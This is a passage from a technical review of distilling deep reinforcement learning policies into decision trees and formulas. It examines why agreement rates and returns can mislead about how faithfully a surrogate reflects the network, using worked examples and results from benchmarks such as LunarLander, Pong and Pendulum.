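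A tree that can split on a weighted sum of variables needs only one split to copy this teacher exactly. *Proper decision trees* (2025) notes that such trees are often smaller and more accurate, although finding the best tree is extremely hard with or without these splits. But people find these slanted splits harder to read, as Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) point out in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*. Their surrogate assigns each state to the nearest of a set of reference points and applies that point's linear formula. The borders between its regions can also run at any angle, and they concede that these borders may be too complex to give any insight.

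### States too rare for the test set

A dense enough sample of states would reveal the staircase. Other disagreements may sit in regions that the test set never reaches. Take a region that comes up once in 100,000 states. A test set of 20,000 independently drawn states misses it altogether with probability

$$(1-10^{-5})^{20{,}000}\approx 0.82$$

In those 82% of cases, the agreement rate is the same whether the surrogate matches the teacher in every state in the region or in none of them.

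Even a perfect agreement score would not settle whether the policies disagree in the region. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, a sample of 20,000 independent states contains no disagreements with probability $(1-p)^{20{,}000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3/20,000. If a test finds no disagreements, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 6,700. The region is 15 times rarer than that, at about 1 in 100,000 states, so the test set would need about 300,000 states to have a 95% chance of including even one from it.

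Even a state that occurs only once in 100,000 steps would come up every 33 minutes on average for a controller that acts 50 times a second.

In practice, test states usually come from rollouts, where each state resembles the one before, and this makes coverage worse. Suppose the agent stays in the region for 20 steps each time it enters. The region still accounts for one state in 100,000, but the agent enters it only once per 2 million steps, or once per 10,000 rollouts of 200 steps. A test set of 20,000 states from complete rollouts contains 100 rollouts, so it misses the region 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, the 20 states from a single visit make the region look 100 times as common as it is.

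Correlation affects the fitting data in the same way. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* fitted each of its drone-coordination trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from only 1,000 episodes. A situation that arises in one episode out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from such data, however many states each episode supplies. Correlation can also inflate a score. If the test set consists of random pairs instead of whole rollouts, the states just before and after a test state are probably in the training data, which makes the test easier than a fresh rollout.

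It helps to know where a tree and its network disagree, but the share of disagreements in a type of state is not the tree's error rate there. The drone trees agreed with their networks on 97.9% of held-out pairs. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded areas and only 7% in states where another drone was within a distance of 2 on the grid. That 7% corresponds to about 0.15% of all states, so the tree's error rate in close encounters depends on how common they are. The tree is wrong in 1.5% of close encounters if they make up 10% of states, but in 15% of them if they make up 1%. The study also gives a worst-case bound on how much more likely a collision could be under the network than under the tree. With 2.1% disagreement and 200 steps, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, as the study acknowledges.

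Statisticians call the total probability of everything a sample has not shown its missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of missing mass is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 400 states appear exactly once in a sample of 20,000, then an estimated 2% of future states will be new. For continuous states, one would have to count grid cells or leaves instead. *Just Wing It* (2024) studies the same problem for Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, as happens when a fixed policy controls the agent. Earlier work that it cites found conditions under which the Good–Turing estimate still works for these chains. But if the agent stays in every state for a few steps, no state appears exactly once, and the estimate is zero no matter how much remains unseen. Even a good estimate would measure only how much is missing, not whether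 the two policies agree there.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) similarly argues that when catastrophic failures are extremely rare, random sampling can't provide the guarantees that a highly reliable system needs. Some researchers therefore search deliberately for rare disagreements.

### When agreement ranks surrogates in the wrong order

Agreement counts all states equally, so testing every state would not solve the problem either. Bastani and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.3 that agreement can rank a useless surrogate above an almost perfect one. Their proof uses a chain of states numbered from $-k$ to $k$, with a horizon of $T = 3(k+1)$ steps.

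Let $k = 9$, so that $T = 30$. The agent starts in the middle, at state 0, and can move left, right or down. Moving down from state −8 gives a reward of 30. State 9, at the right-hand end, gives a reward of $T-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any constant between 0 and 1, so the reward is 29.5 if $\alpha = 0.5$. The run ends after either reward. It also ends, with no reward, if the agent walks off the left-hand end or tries an unavailable move, such as moving down from any state other than −8.

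The teacher moves left eight times, then down, and collects 30. Only two surrogates are possible, one that always moves left and one that always moves right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| States on its own path | 0 to −9 | 0 to 9 |
| Disagreements with the teacher | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Total value loss | 30 | 0.5 |

Always left matches the teacher until state −8, where it misses the turn-off and so earns no reward. Always right disagrees with the teacher in every state except the last, where right is the only move available, yet it gets almost the full reward. A longer chain widens the contrast. With $k = 99$, always left agrees with the teacher in 99% of the states on its path and earns nothing, while always right agrees in 1% and earns 299.5 out of 300.

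Value loss, the reward lost by letting the surrogate choose one action before the teacher takes over again, ranks them correctly. For always left, the whole loss of 30 occurs in state −8. For always right, a step in the wrong direction loses nothing in states 0 to 7, because the teacher would still have time to walk back and collect 30. The step to the right reduces the reward only in state 8, from 30 to 29.5. The theorem states that as $T$ increases, the disagreement rate of always left shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ while its average value loss per step stays constant. For always right, the disagreement rate stays constant while the average value loss per step shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

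The chain is artificial, but a test environment in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* has much the same structure. In PotholeWorld, an agent travels 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward per unit than the others. The other two lanes contain about 33 potholes, split roughly evenly, and each one subtracts 5 points. An ideal teacher weaves between those two lanes and scores 50. A surrogate that always takes the second lane would agree with the teacher in perhaps half of all states, but it would hit about 17 potholes and score about −33. One that always takes the first lane would never agree with the teacher but would score about 45.

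The always-right policy is still not a good explanation of the chain's teacher, because it gets the direction of travel wrong from the start. The always-left policy describes most of the path correctly but omits the turn-off, which is the reason for going left. Its return of zero does at least show that something is missing, because two policies can't have such different returns from the same start unless they differ somewhere important.

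### What value weighting gives up

VIPER's sampling weight, $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, is meant to avoid this problem, but it has a drawback for explanation. Two states in Pong, again with invented numbers, show how the weight works. In state A, the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, the agent has plenty of time to get back into position, and even the worst move lowers the expected winning margin by only 0.001 points. In state B, the ball is about to arrive, and the worst move misses it and lowers the expected margin from 5 points to 3.5. The weight is therefore 0.001 for state A and 1.5 for state B.

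VIPER is therefore 1,500 times as likely to draw state B as state A. If 95% of the collected states are like A and 5% are like B, about 99% of the resampled data will be like B. A small tree fitted to these data will use nearly all its splits to distinguish between situations in which the ball is about to arrive. For all other situations, it may have a single leaf with the action "stay", even if the network always moves the paddle back towards the centre.

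Disagreeing in states like A loses very little reward. If 95% of the states in the tree's own rollouts are like A, and the tree disagrees with the network in all of them, the agreement rate could be as low as 5%. Over 1,000 steps, those disagreements would lose at most 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.001, or just under 1 point.

This is a sensible trade for a controller that has to be small. To reach a return of 20 out of 21 in Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 127 nodes using VIPER and one with 3,459 nodes using DAgger. They think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes critical states. But the VIPER tree is presumably smaller partly because it leaves out distinctions that the network makes in other states. The fitting procedure gave little weight to states where the ball is moving away, so the small tree is weak evidence of what the network does in them.

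The weight is also a cruder measure than value loss, because it depends on the worst action in a state rather than the one the surrogate picks. In the chain, trying to move down in the wrong place ends the run with nothing, so the weight is 30 in every state from −8 to 8, even where a step in the wrong direction is harmless. With equal weights, always left looks better again, because it disagrees with the teacher once on the teacher's path and always right disagrees nine times. Further rounds of data collection don't help, since always left keeps visiting the same states. If VIPER could choose only between these two policies, it would settle on the one that earns nothing. Theorem 2.3 therefore supports using value loss, but not VIPER's sampling weight.

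*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses an objective closer to value loss. It fits a tree to a policy that decides when an overloaded language-model service should give lower-quality answers. With $\mu(s)$ for how often a state occurs, $a^*$ for the best action and $Q$ measuring cost instead of reward, the tree should minimize

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\left[Q(s,\text{tree}(s))-Q(s,a^*)\right]$$

This penalizes the tree for the return lost through its own choice, and would rank the two policies in the chain correctly. But like value loss, it does not penalize the tree for differing from the teacher where the choice does not affect the return.

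For continuous actions, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) weights the squared difference between the teacher's and the surrogate's actions by the return that followed. The teacher is a network that adjusts a wind farm's output to help balance the Belgian grid, and the surrogate adds up a few curves and heat maps that people can inspect. In some states every controller loses money, so high returns alone would be a poor guide to which decisions matter. The weights therefore use the extra profit compared with a simple price-threshold rule. Weighting reduced the average cost from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt installed per 15-minute settlement period, but the surrogate reproduced 57% of the variance in the teacher's actions with or without it. The improvement didn't show up in the fit, though it is small and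 comes from half a year of data.

Deproost and colleagues use the teacher's values to decide where their surrogate needs more detail, adding regions where the estimated value of the surrogate's action is low. A low value can mean that the action is bad, or that the state is bad and no action would help. In three of four tasks, returns were about as high when they placed new regions at random. The values gave a clear advantage only in the fourth, a simulated walking task. As with VIPER, the main benefit was a smaller surrogate. The value-guided surrogates needed far fewer regions, for example 56 on average instead of 152 for a simulated lunar lander.

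### When the value estimates are wrong

So far we have assumed that the teacher's values are correct, but they are usually estimates. In that case, the sampling weight depends on the estimated value of the worst action. This is probably the least reliable estimate, because a trained teacher rarely takes that action and so collects little data about it.

If the network estimates that missing the ball in state B leaves a margin of 4.99 instead of 3.5, the weight falls from 1.5 to 0.01. The state then enters the sample 150 times less often than it should, and the tree may choose the wrong action there. The opposite error fills the sample with harmless states. VIPER picks its final tree by validation, which may catch a mistake in a common state, but the validation rollouts may never reach a rare one.

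Small errors can also add up when value loss is used to estimate the return gap. If each estimate of $V$ and $Q$ is off by at most $\eta$, the value loss in a state can be off by $2\eta$, and the estimated gap over a rollout of $T$ steps by $2\eta T$. In a 200-step cart-pole rollout, an error of a tenth of a step in each estimate could shift the estimated gap by up to 40 steps. Running both policies and comparing their returns avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which decisions caused the gap.

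VIPER uses log probabilities for teachers without action values, but these can also introduce errors. Log probabilities track action values when a policy is optimal under an objective that also rewards randomness. Many teachers aren't trained that way, and a network can give one action a very high probability even when the choice hardly matters. If it gives two actions probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% in a harmless state, and 70% and 30% in a critical one, their log probabilities differ by 6.9 in the harmless state and 0.8 in the critical one. VIPER would then be about eight times as likely to sample the harmless state.

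It is hard to say how much such errors matter in practice. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* compares VIPER trees from two teachers, one with learned values and one with values calculated backwards from the end of the episode. The average rewards were practically the same in all three tasks, including 46.3 out of 50 for both in PotholeWorld, so learned values did no visible harm to the return in these small tasks. But the PotholeWorld trees had an average depth of 6.0 with learned values and 9.2 with calculated ones, so a reader would get rather different accounts of how to drive down the road from trees that earned nearly equal rewards.

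## Benchmark results on agreement and reward

Benchmark studies usually run the surrogate and the teacher on the task the teacher learned and compare their returns. Few also report how often the two policies choose the same action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports both. In one of its tests, the surrogate that agreed with the teacher more often earned less than a quarter of the reward earned by the one that agreed less often.

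### Agreement and return in ReShap

*ReShap* is a preprint about a distillation method of the same name. Qian and colleagues trained teachers with three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns action values, and A2C and PPO, which learn action probabilities. The tasks were two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently between two flags. They ran the teachers for 1,000 episodes per task, recorded every state and action, and fitted surrogates to the recordings by behaviour cloning.

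The table compares decision trees with two kinds of formula, logistic regression and linear regression, and gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes only one weighted sum, rounds it to a whole number, and picks the action with that number.

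| Task and teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

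On LunarLander with the DQN teacher, the tree agreed with the network on 78.0% of states and logistic regression on 73.0%. But the tree earned less than half the teacher's return, while logistic regression earned nearly twice as much as the teacher. Bastani and colleagues had proved, using an artificial chain of states, that a surrogate with higher agreement can earn less reward, and this result is an example on a standard benchmark. The agreement rates don't show in which states each surrogate disagreed with the teacher. The tree's errors may fall in more critical states, such as those just above the ground, or logistic regression may correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

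Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will fly the lander, but less sense if it is meant to explain the network. Logistic regression chooses a different action from the network in more than a quarter of states. It also hides the network's main weakness, so anyone who judged the network by this surrogate would expect the network to land far better than it does.

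Linear regression fails on LunarLander because it averages action numbers as if they were quantities. The actions are numbered 0 (do nothing), 1 (left engine), 2 (main engine) and 3 (right engine). In a state where the data point equally to the left and right engines, the average is 2, so the surrogate fires the main engine. These errors add up over the episode and the lander crashes. The formula can still be right in individual states, so checking a few examples by hand could easily miss the problem. In one worked example for the PPO teacher, it gives 2.02 and correctly selects the main engine.

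The table omits the A2C teachers for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state. The MsPacman teacher took action 8 in all 173,506 states, and the RoadRunner teacher took action 4 in all 278,159. A tree with a single leaf always outputs the same action, so it can match such a teacher perfectly. As noted in the preprint, these matches are not evidence about the distillation method. Including them in an average would make every surrogate look better. They also don't show that the network ignores its input, since it might act differently in states that its own rollouts never reach.

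The preprint reports agreement and return for the full trees, but it prints them cut down to a depth of three, or at most eight leaves. The 78.0% therefore doesn't apply to the printed tree. Cutting a tree merges leaves with different actions, so the printed tree probably agrees with the network less often.

### Percentages of a weak teacher's return

When a surrogate's return is reported as a percentage of its teacher's, the result depends as much on the teacher as on the surrogate. Suppose two LunarLander teachers average 250 and 50 points, and each has a surrogate that scores 100 points less. The surrogates get 60% and −100% respectively, although both lose the same number of points. If a teacher averages −100, a surrogate that scores −200 would get 200%, which looks like an improvement.

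The DQN teacher in *ReShap* probably had a positive average score, since the crashing surrogate scored a negative percentage of it. But the average can't have been high. The best LunarLander teacher in the other studies below averages 262 points. If that is close to the highest possible score, the surrogate at 198.4% had a teacher that averaged no more than about 132 points, and the tree would have scored at most 60. Qian and colleagues also consider the DQN and A2C teachers for this task weaker than the PPO teacher.

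With a teacher like this, 198.4% is much less impressive than it sounds, and −1,471.0% makes linear regression look worse than it would next to a strong teacher. The row for the PPO teacher is easier to interpret. There, the formula and the network have almost the same return, and the tree's return is about a fifth lower.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these problems in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* by scaling returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. If a random policy had a return of −200 in the invented example above, the two surrogates would score 0.78 and 0.60 instead of 60% and −100%. This scale still exaggerates differences when the teacher is barely better than random, so it is best to publish the raw returns as well.

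### Returns on a wider range of tasks

Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 surrogates, by far the largest number in these studies. They used trained networks from a public collection as teachers and compared linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees with slanted splits, and small neural networks. On simple control tasks such as cart-pole, the surrogates almost always matched their teachers' returns. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best method of fitting them. The best kind of surrogate depended on the task, and small networks tended to do best on the simple control tasks and trees on Atari.

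*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), a manuscript still under revision, gives raw returns for ten pairs of teachers and trees. Each tree could have up to 1,024 leaves, which is already too many for a person to understand. HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Swimmer are simulated robots that the agent has to move forward.

| Task | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|
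| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

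Most trees get returns close to their teachers', but the HalfCheetah tree gets only 56% of its teacher's return and the Walker2d tree only 46%. Some trees are also less consistent than their teachers. The CartPole tree averages only 12 points below its teacher, but it sometimes misses the full 500 that the teacher always gets. The tree's returns vary about twice as much as the teacher's on Pendulum, and more than two and a half times as much on Walker2d.

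On LunarLander with discrete actions, the tree scores 84 points higher than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher may have overfitted and that the simpler tree generalizes better. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a surrogate in *ReShap* also outscored a weak LunarLander teacher. In both cases, the higher return is evidence that the surrogate behaves differently from the network.

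Trees distilled in 2018 also scored close to their teachers, although the trees were large. The Pong teacher of Bastani and colleagues won by the maximum margin of 21 points, averaged over 50 rollouts. A VIPER tree needed 769 nodes to do the same, and a DAgger tree needed 7,967. VIPER reached 20 points with only 127 nodes, so the last point took about six times as many nodes. For HalfCheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and its teacher scored 4,189. The paper doesn't report agreement rates. The two Pong trees that scored 21 differ tenfold in size, and we can't tell from their equal returns which of them behaves more like the network.

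The older HalfCheetah tree kept 96% of its teacher's return. Ringer and Tokic's newer tree kept only 56% but scored about 1,000 points more. If scores on the two versions of the task are comparable, the newer tree is the better controller, and its percentage is lower only because its teacher is much stronger.

### How much of the gap comes from size

Ringer and Tokic think the HalfCheetah and Walker2d gaps are probably due to the trees being too small. The older HalfCheetah tree is consistent with this, since its 9,757 nodes include 4,879 leaves, almost five times their limit. But its teacher was weaker and may have been easier to copy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

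Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test, changing only tree size, in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. They trained networks with PPO and used a version of DAgger to distill them into trees of depth 5 and depth 8, which averaged 60 and 292 nodes. On Pendulum, the average return rose from −1,251 with the smaller trees to −854 with the larger ones, compared with −191 for the networks. On CartPole, it rose from 446 to 476 out of 500. In a small grid world with lava and a gap to walk through, it rose from 0.458 to 0.799, slightly above the network's 0.760. More leaves clearly help in these tasks, although the larger trees are still far worse than the networks on Pendulum.

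Marton and colleagues also used a method called SYMPOL to train trees directly on reward, without a teacher. These trees averaged about 50 nodes, fewer than even the depth-5 surrogates, and scored 500 on CartPole and −323 on Pendulum. Since these smaller trees did better, the distilled trees weren't too small to do well at these tasks. SYMPOL may have had some advantage because the researchers tuned its settings for the tree's own reward, while they tuned the networks for the networks' reward. This is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 500 points on Pendulum.

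This result applies only to return. Training a tree directly can produce a simple strategy that suits a small tree, whereas a surrogate has to copy the network's strategy, which may need far more leaves. A small tree can therefore achieve a high return even if no small tree agrees closely with the network.

The results for LunarLander vary so much between studies that size can't be the whole story.

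| Study | Surrogate | Teacher's return | Surrogate's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marton and colleagues | Tree of depth 5 | 241 | −197 |
| Marton and colleagues | Tree of depth 8 | 241 | −150 |
| Ringer and Tokic, continuous actions | Tree with 1,024 leaves | 262 | 236 |
| Ringer and Tokic, continuous actions | The same tree, pruned to 32 leaves | 262 | 206 |
| Deproost and colleagues, continuous actions | About 56 linear formulas | 162 | 155 |

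A tree of depth 5 can have up to 32 leaves, as many as the pruned tree that scored about 400 points more. The teachers and action types differ, so the table isn't a ranking of methods. No single row shows how well trees in general can copy a LunarLander network.

### Inputs the surrogate never sees

A surrogate may also lack information that the teacher uses. In Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment, the network takes images of the screen as input. The tree takes a short list of numbers that describe the ball's position and velocity and the motion of the paddle it controls, but not the opponent's paddle.

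Suppose the network sometimes uses the opponent's position, which is not one of the tree's inputs. In a group of states where the tree's inputs are all equal, the network moves up in 70% of the states and down in 30%, depending on where the opponent is. The tree has to give the same action in all of these states, so it can agree with the network in at most 70% of them. Adding leaves or training data would not raise this limit.

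Leaving the opponent's paddle out of the tree's inputs need not reduce the return, and the Pong tree won by the maximum margin without it. The tree could still be a misleading explanation of the network, because it can't show any influence the paddle has on the network's actions. The Atari surrogates of Kohler and colleagues also take object positions as input instead of pixels. Missing inputs may be one reason they fell short of their teachers, but the experiments don't separate this from other possible causes.

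In contrast, Qian and colleagues used an image-processing network for the two Atari games to reduce the screen to 16 numbers, which the surrogate tree takes as input. This network appears to be part of the teacher's own architecture. That may help explain why the trees did so well on both games, since the network has already done the difficult part of interpreting the screen. The drawback is that the 16 numbers have no clear meaning. For example, one split in the MsPacman tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, which a person can check but not understand.

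### Coarse actions

A tree with 32 leaves and one fixed action per leaf can apply at most 32 different forces, while a network can vary the force smoothly. The tree's action will therefore differ slightly from the network's in almost every state. How much this reduces the return depends on the task.

Pendulum is a useful example because its reward is a short formula. The agent has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, and each step gives

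$$-\left(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,\tau^2\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity and $\tau$ the torque. Switching between torques of 2 and −2 for all 200 steps of an episode adds a penalty of only 200 × 0.001 × 4, or 0.8 points. Wobbling by 0.05 radians around the upright position adds another 0.5 points. A pendulum that hangs straight down, by contrast, loses about 10 points in a single step.

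The larger distilled trees of Marton and colleagues scored 663 points less than the networks on Pendulum, which equals the penalty for about 67 additional steps hanging straight down. Jerky balancing alone can't explain this gap, because a tree that balances jerkily would get nearly the same return as a network that balances smoothly. The trees must have left the pendulum away from upright for a large part of many episodes. Coarse torques may contribute if they make the pendulum fall.

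A surrogate can avoid coarse actions by using a formula in each region, as Deproost and colleagues do with their linear pieces. On the continuous version of MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, a surrogate with about six pieces scored 90.8 and the network scored 93.7. But on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the surrogate scored 226 and the network 313. That surrogate had about 117 pieces and could vary its actions smoothly within each, so coarse actions can't account for the whole gap.

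### Losses from conversion and pruning

Some surrogates perform well until they are simplified. A soft decision tree, for example, can use several variables in each split and sends every state partly down both branches. It can therefore be trained like a neural network, but it is hard to read. Converting it to an ordinary tree means keeping one variable per split and sending each state down only one branch.

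Marton and colleagues measured returns before and after converting soft trees to ordinary ones. The return fell from 500 to 128 on CartPole and from −310 to −1,343 on Pendulum. The trees weren't trained further between the two measurements, so these losses come from the conversion itself. If someone measures agreement on a soft tree but publishes the converted tree as an explanation, the agreement rate doesn't apply to the published tree.

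Pruning can have the same effect. Ringer and Tokic run a tree, count how often it visits each node, and remove the least visited ones. Some rarely visited nodes are essential for a high return, so they test the pruned tree and restore the nodes if the return falls too far. If removing a group of nodes fails the test, they split the group in half and try each half separately, until they find the nodes that must stay. The required return can fall along with the previous tree's return until it reaches a fixed minimum, so small losses can add up.

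The return doesn't fall steadily as the tree shrinks. On LunarLander with continuous actions, it fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. Returns within each test had a spread of about 90 to 170 points, so differences of a few points mean little. The broader pattern suggests that the return depends on which leaves remain as well as how many.

This procedure suits a tree that will replace the network, but it has two drawbacks for a tree that is meant to explain the network. It does not test whether the pruned tree still agrees with the network, and it counts visits during the tree's own rollouts. If the network often enters a region that the tree avoids, the nodes for that region get few visits and are among the first to be pruned.

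### When the fitting method misses a better surrogate

Even with enough leaves and the right inputs, the fitting method may fail to find a good surrogate, partly because of the training data. Kohler and colleagues compared imitation methods using the same teachers and kinds of surrogates, and behaviour cloning did clearly worse than DAgger on the simple control tasks and the simulated robots. They think this is probably because the two methods train on different states.

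This could also explain some of the BipedalWalker gap, since Deproost and colleagues fitted their formulas only to states from the teacher's rollouts. Adding more pieces did not close the gap. When they placed new pieces at random instead of using the teacher's value estimates, they got about 364 pieces and an average return of 195, compared with 226 for the 117 pieces placed by value.

CART may also miss the best tree for its data. Marton and colleagues directly trained small trees that earned much higher returns than the distilled ones. It's unclear whether distillation also missed trees with higher agreement, because nobody knows how closely the best tree of that size could match the network.

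Image classification provides a more direct test, because the student can have the same architecture as the teacher, so an exact copy is possible. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that such students often still made noticeably different predictions from their teachers, and identified difficulties in optimization as a key reason. It also found that students that matched their teachers more closely weren't always more accurate. The students were neural networks and the task had no rollouts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trees. But the result means that poor agreement doesn't prove a surrogate is too simple to express what the network does.

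## Experiments in which similar reward hides different behaviour

Two policies can easily earn the same return while behaving differently if a task has several good solutions, or if even crude policies can reach the benchmark's maximum score.

### Several good solutions to one task

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural policies on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task that differed only in random seed. Both algorithms they tested reached high returns, but policies from different runs of the same algorithm chose very different actions. In one task, where a simulated cheetah has to run, three policies started from the same position, but one began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

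They then changed the training so that a policy acts more randomly while its value estimates are still unreliable. This reduced the difference between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and with well-chosen settings the returns didn't fall. Their measure compares action probabilities, which makes more random policies look more alike, so they also compared the actions themselves and found that these had also become more similar.

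These policies were separately trained networks, not surrogates. A surrogate learns from its teacher's actions, so it should resemble the teacher more than a separately trained network does. But a similar return is weak evidence of this resemblance, because a network that never saw the teacher's actions could earn the same return.

A teacher itself can also switch between several good actions. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka, 2026) distilled a network that gives probabilities for different ways of reconnecting a power grid. The training data contained three randomly drawn actions for each state. A tree with 100 leaves matched the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes matched it in only 63.3%, probably because the small tree learns the network's most common choices while the forest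 averages over the inconsistent data. If the network picks action A 60% of the time in some state and action B the other 40%, a tree that always picks A counts as a full match for that state, even though it doesn't show that the network also uses B.

### The score ceiling in cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues used a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move to the right. A VIPER tree with one test and two leaves earned the full 200 points, as did its neural teacher. A policy that holds the pole almost still and one that lets it rock close to the limit can both earn this maximum score.

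Bastani and colleagues then dropped the rightward movement and tried to prove that the tree was stable. A controller is stable if the cart and pole settle at the goal from every starting state in some region around it. The tree again scored 200, but neither the tree nor the network was stable. They point out that the reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height. The choice of actions probably also made stability harder to achieve, since the agent had to push left or right at every step and could never leave the cart at rest.

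To get a stable tree, they replaced the neural teacher with a controller calculated from the equations of motion, allowed forces of any size up to a maximum, and put a linear formula in each leaf. This tree also scored 200. Using a close approximation of the equations of motion, they proved that the tree returns the system to the goal whenever all four state variables start within 0.03 of the goal.

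The score of 200 therefore does not show whether a policy is stable. In this case, the tree and its network were both unstable, so inferring the network's instability from the tree's would have been correct only by chance.

### A tree that balances by switching

The inverted pendulum is much like cart-pole, but the force can vary continuously, from −3 to 3 in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project from July 2026. The agent earns 1 point for every step in which the pole leans less than 0.2095 radians (12 degrees), and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The teacher is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. It scored 1,000 in every test episode and held the pole almost vertical with a smoothly varying force.

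The surrogate is a tree of depth 7, so it can apply at most 128 different forces. Two measures made the network easier to copy. Random noise added to the teacher's actions during data collection brought the pole close to falling, so the data included recoveries. The tree also had an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so a single split could draw a slanted boundary instead of approximating it with a staircase of several splits.

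The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in all 50 episodes, and on a fixed set of states its forces closely matched the network's. But when the tree was in control, the pole kept swinging from side to side and the force rapidly changed direction.

A tree that closely copies a network can still produce a limit cycle, which is a repeating motion that a system settles into, and chattering, which is rapid switching of the control force. As an invented example, suppose that near the vertical the network applies a force between −0.1 and 0.1, in proportion to the pole's lean. The tree has two leaves for this region, one with a force of −0.1 and one with 0.1. The two policies' forces never differ by more than 0.1, which is less than 2% of the full range. But the network's force fades to zero as the pole straightens, while the tree's force keeps a magnitude of 0.1 until the pole has passed the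 vertical. The tree then pushes the pole back, and the cycle repeats.

The study found the limit cycle by plotting how often each angle occurred. The tree's plot had two peaks, one on either side of the vertical. This is typical of a swinging object, which moves slowest where it reverses direction. If the swing followed a sine wave, the pole would spend about 29% of its time in the outermost tenth of its range and only 6% in the middle tenth. The average angle would hide the swing because the two sides cancel out.

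None of this affects the reward. A swinging pole is rewarded as much as a still one if it stays within the limit, and there is no penalty for using force. The study notes that the chattering could cause severe wear on a real machine. The tree is also misleading as an explanation because it suggests that the network jumps between fixed forces.

Some details of the study are unreliable. The reported pole swing of about 0.5 radians to either side is well beyond the failure limit of 0.2095, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The study gives no figure for how often the force changes direction. It also claims that the bounded swings mathematically prove a form of stability, but 50 simulated episodes can't prove that. The basic finding is still plausible, since any tree without a near-zero force for the upright position should behave this way.

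### Formulas that smooth out the network

Similar returns did go with similar behaviour in one experiment from *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024), at least near the starting states tested. The agent has to swing up and balance a pendulum that hangs from a cart. The teacher has 4,674 parameters, and the surrogate is a cubic polynomial with at most 55 coefficients. From 15 slightly different starts, the two policies moved the cart and pendulum in closely similar ways, and their median returns differed by about 1%.

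With longer training, the network got worse and became unstable near the upright position. A polynomial fitted to this network remained stable, and its median return was about 20% higher. Cubic polynomials can't follow sharp local changes, so the fit probably averaged out the network's erratic outputs. This makes the polynomial a better controller, but it hides the instability that someone checking the network would most need to know about. The same problem arises with the logistic regression that outscored its LunarLander teacher and with the racing programs of Verma and colleagues, which steer more smoothly than the network they imitate.

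Smoothing reduced the return in another task, where the agent controls a cylinder in a flowing fluid to reduce the drag on it. The network had learned to switch between the two extreme control values, with only a thin, curved region of small values between them. The polynomial surrogate made this region too wide and reduced drag by about 3.7%, compared with 8.7% for the network. In the inverted pendulum, by contrast, a tree had replaced smooth control with switching. Both surrogates introduced features of their own form, but this affected the reward only in the drag task.

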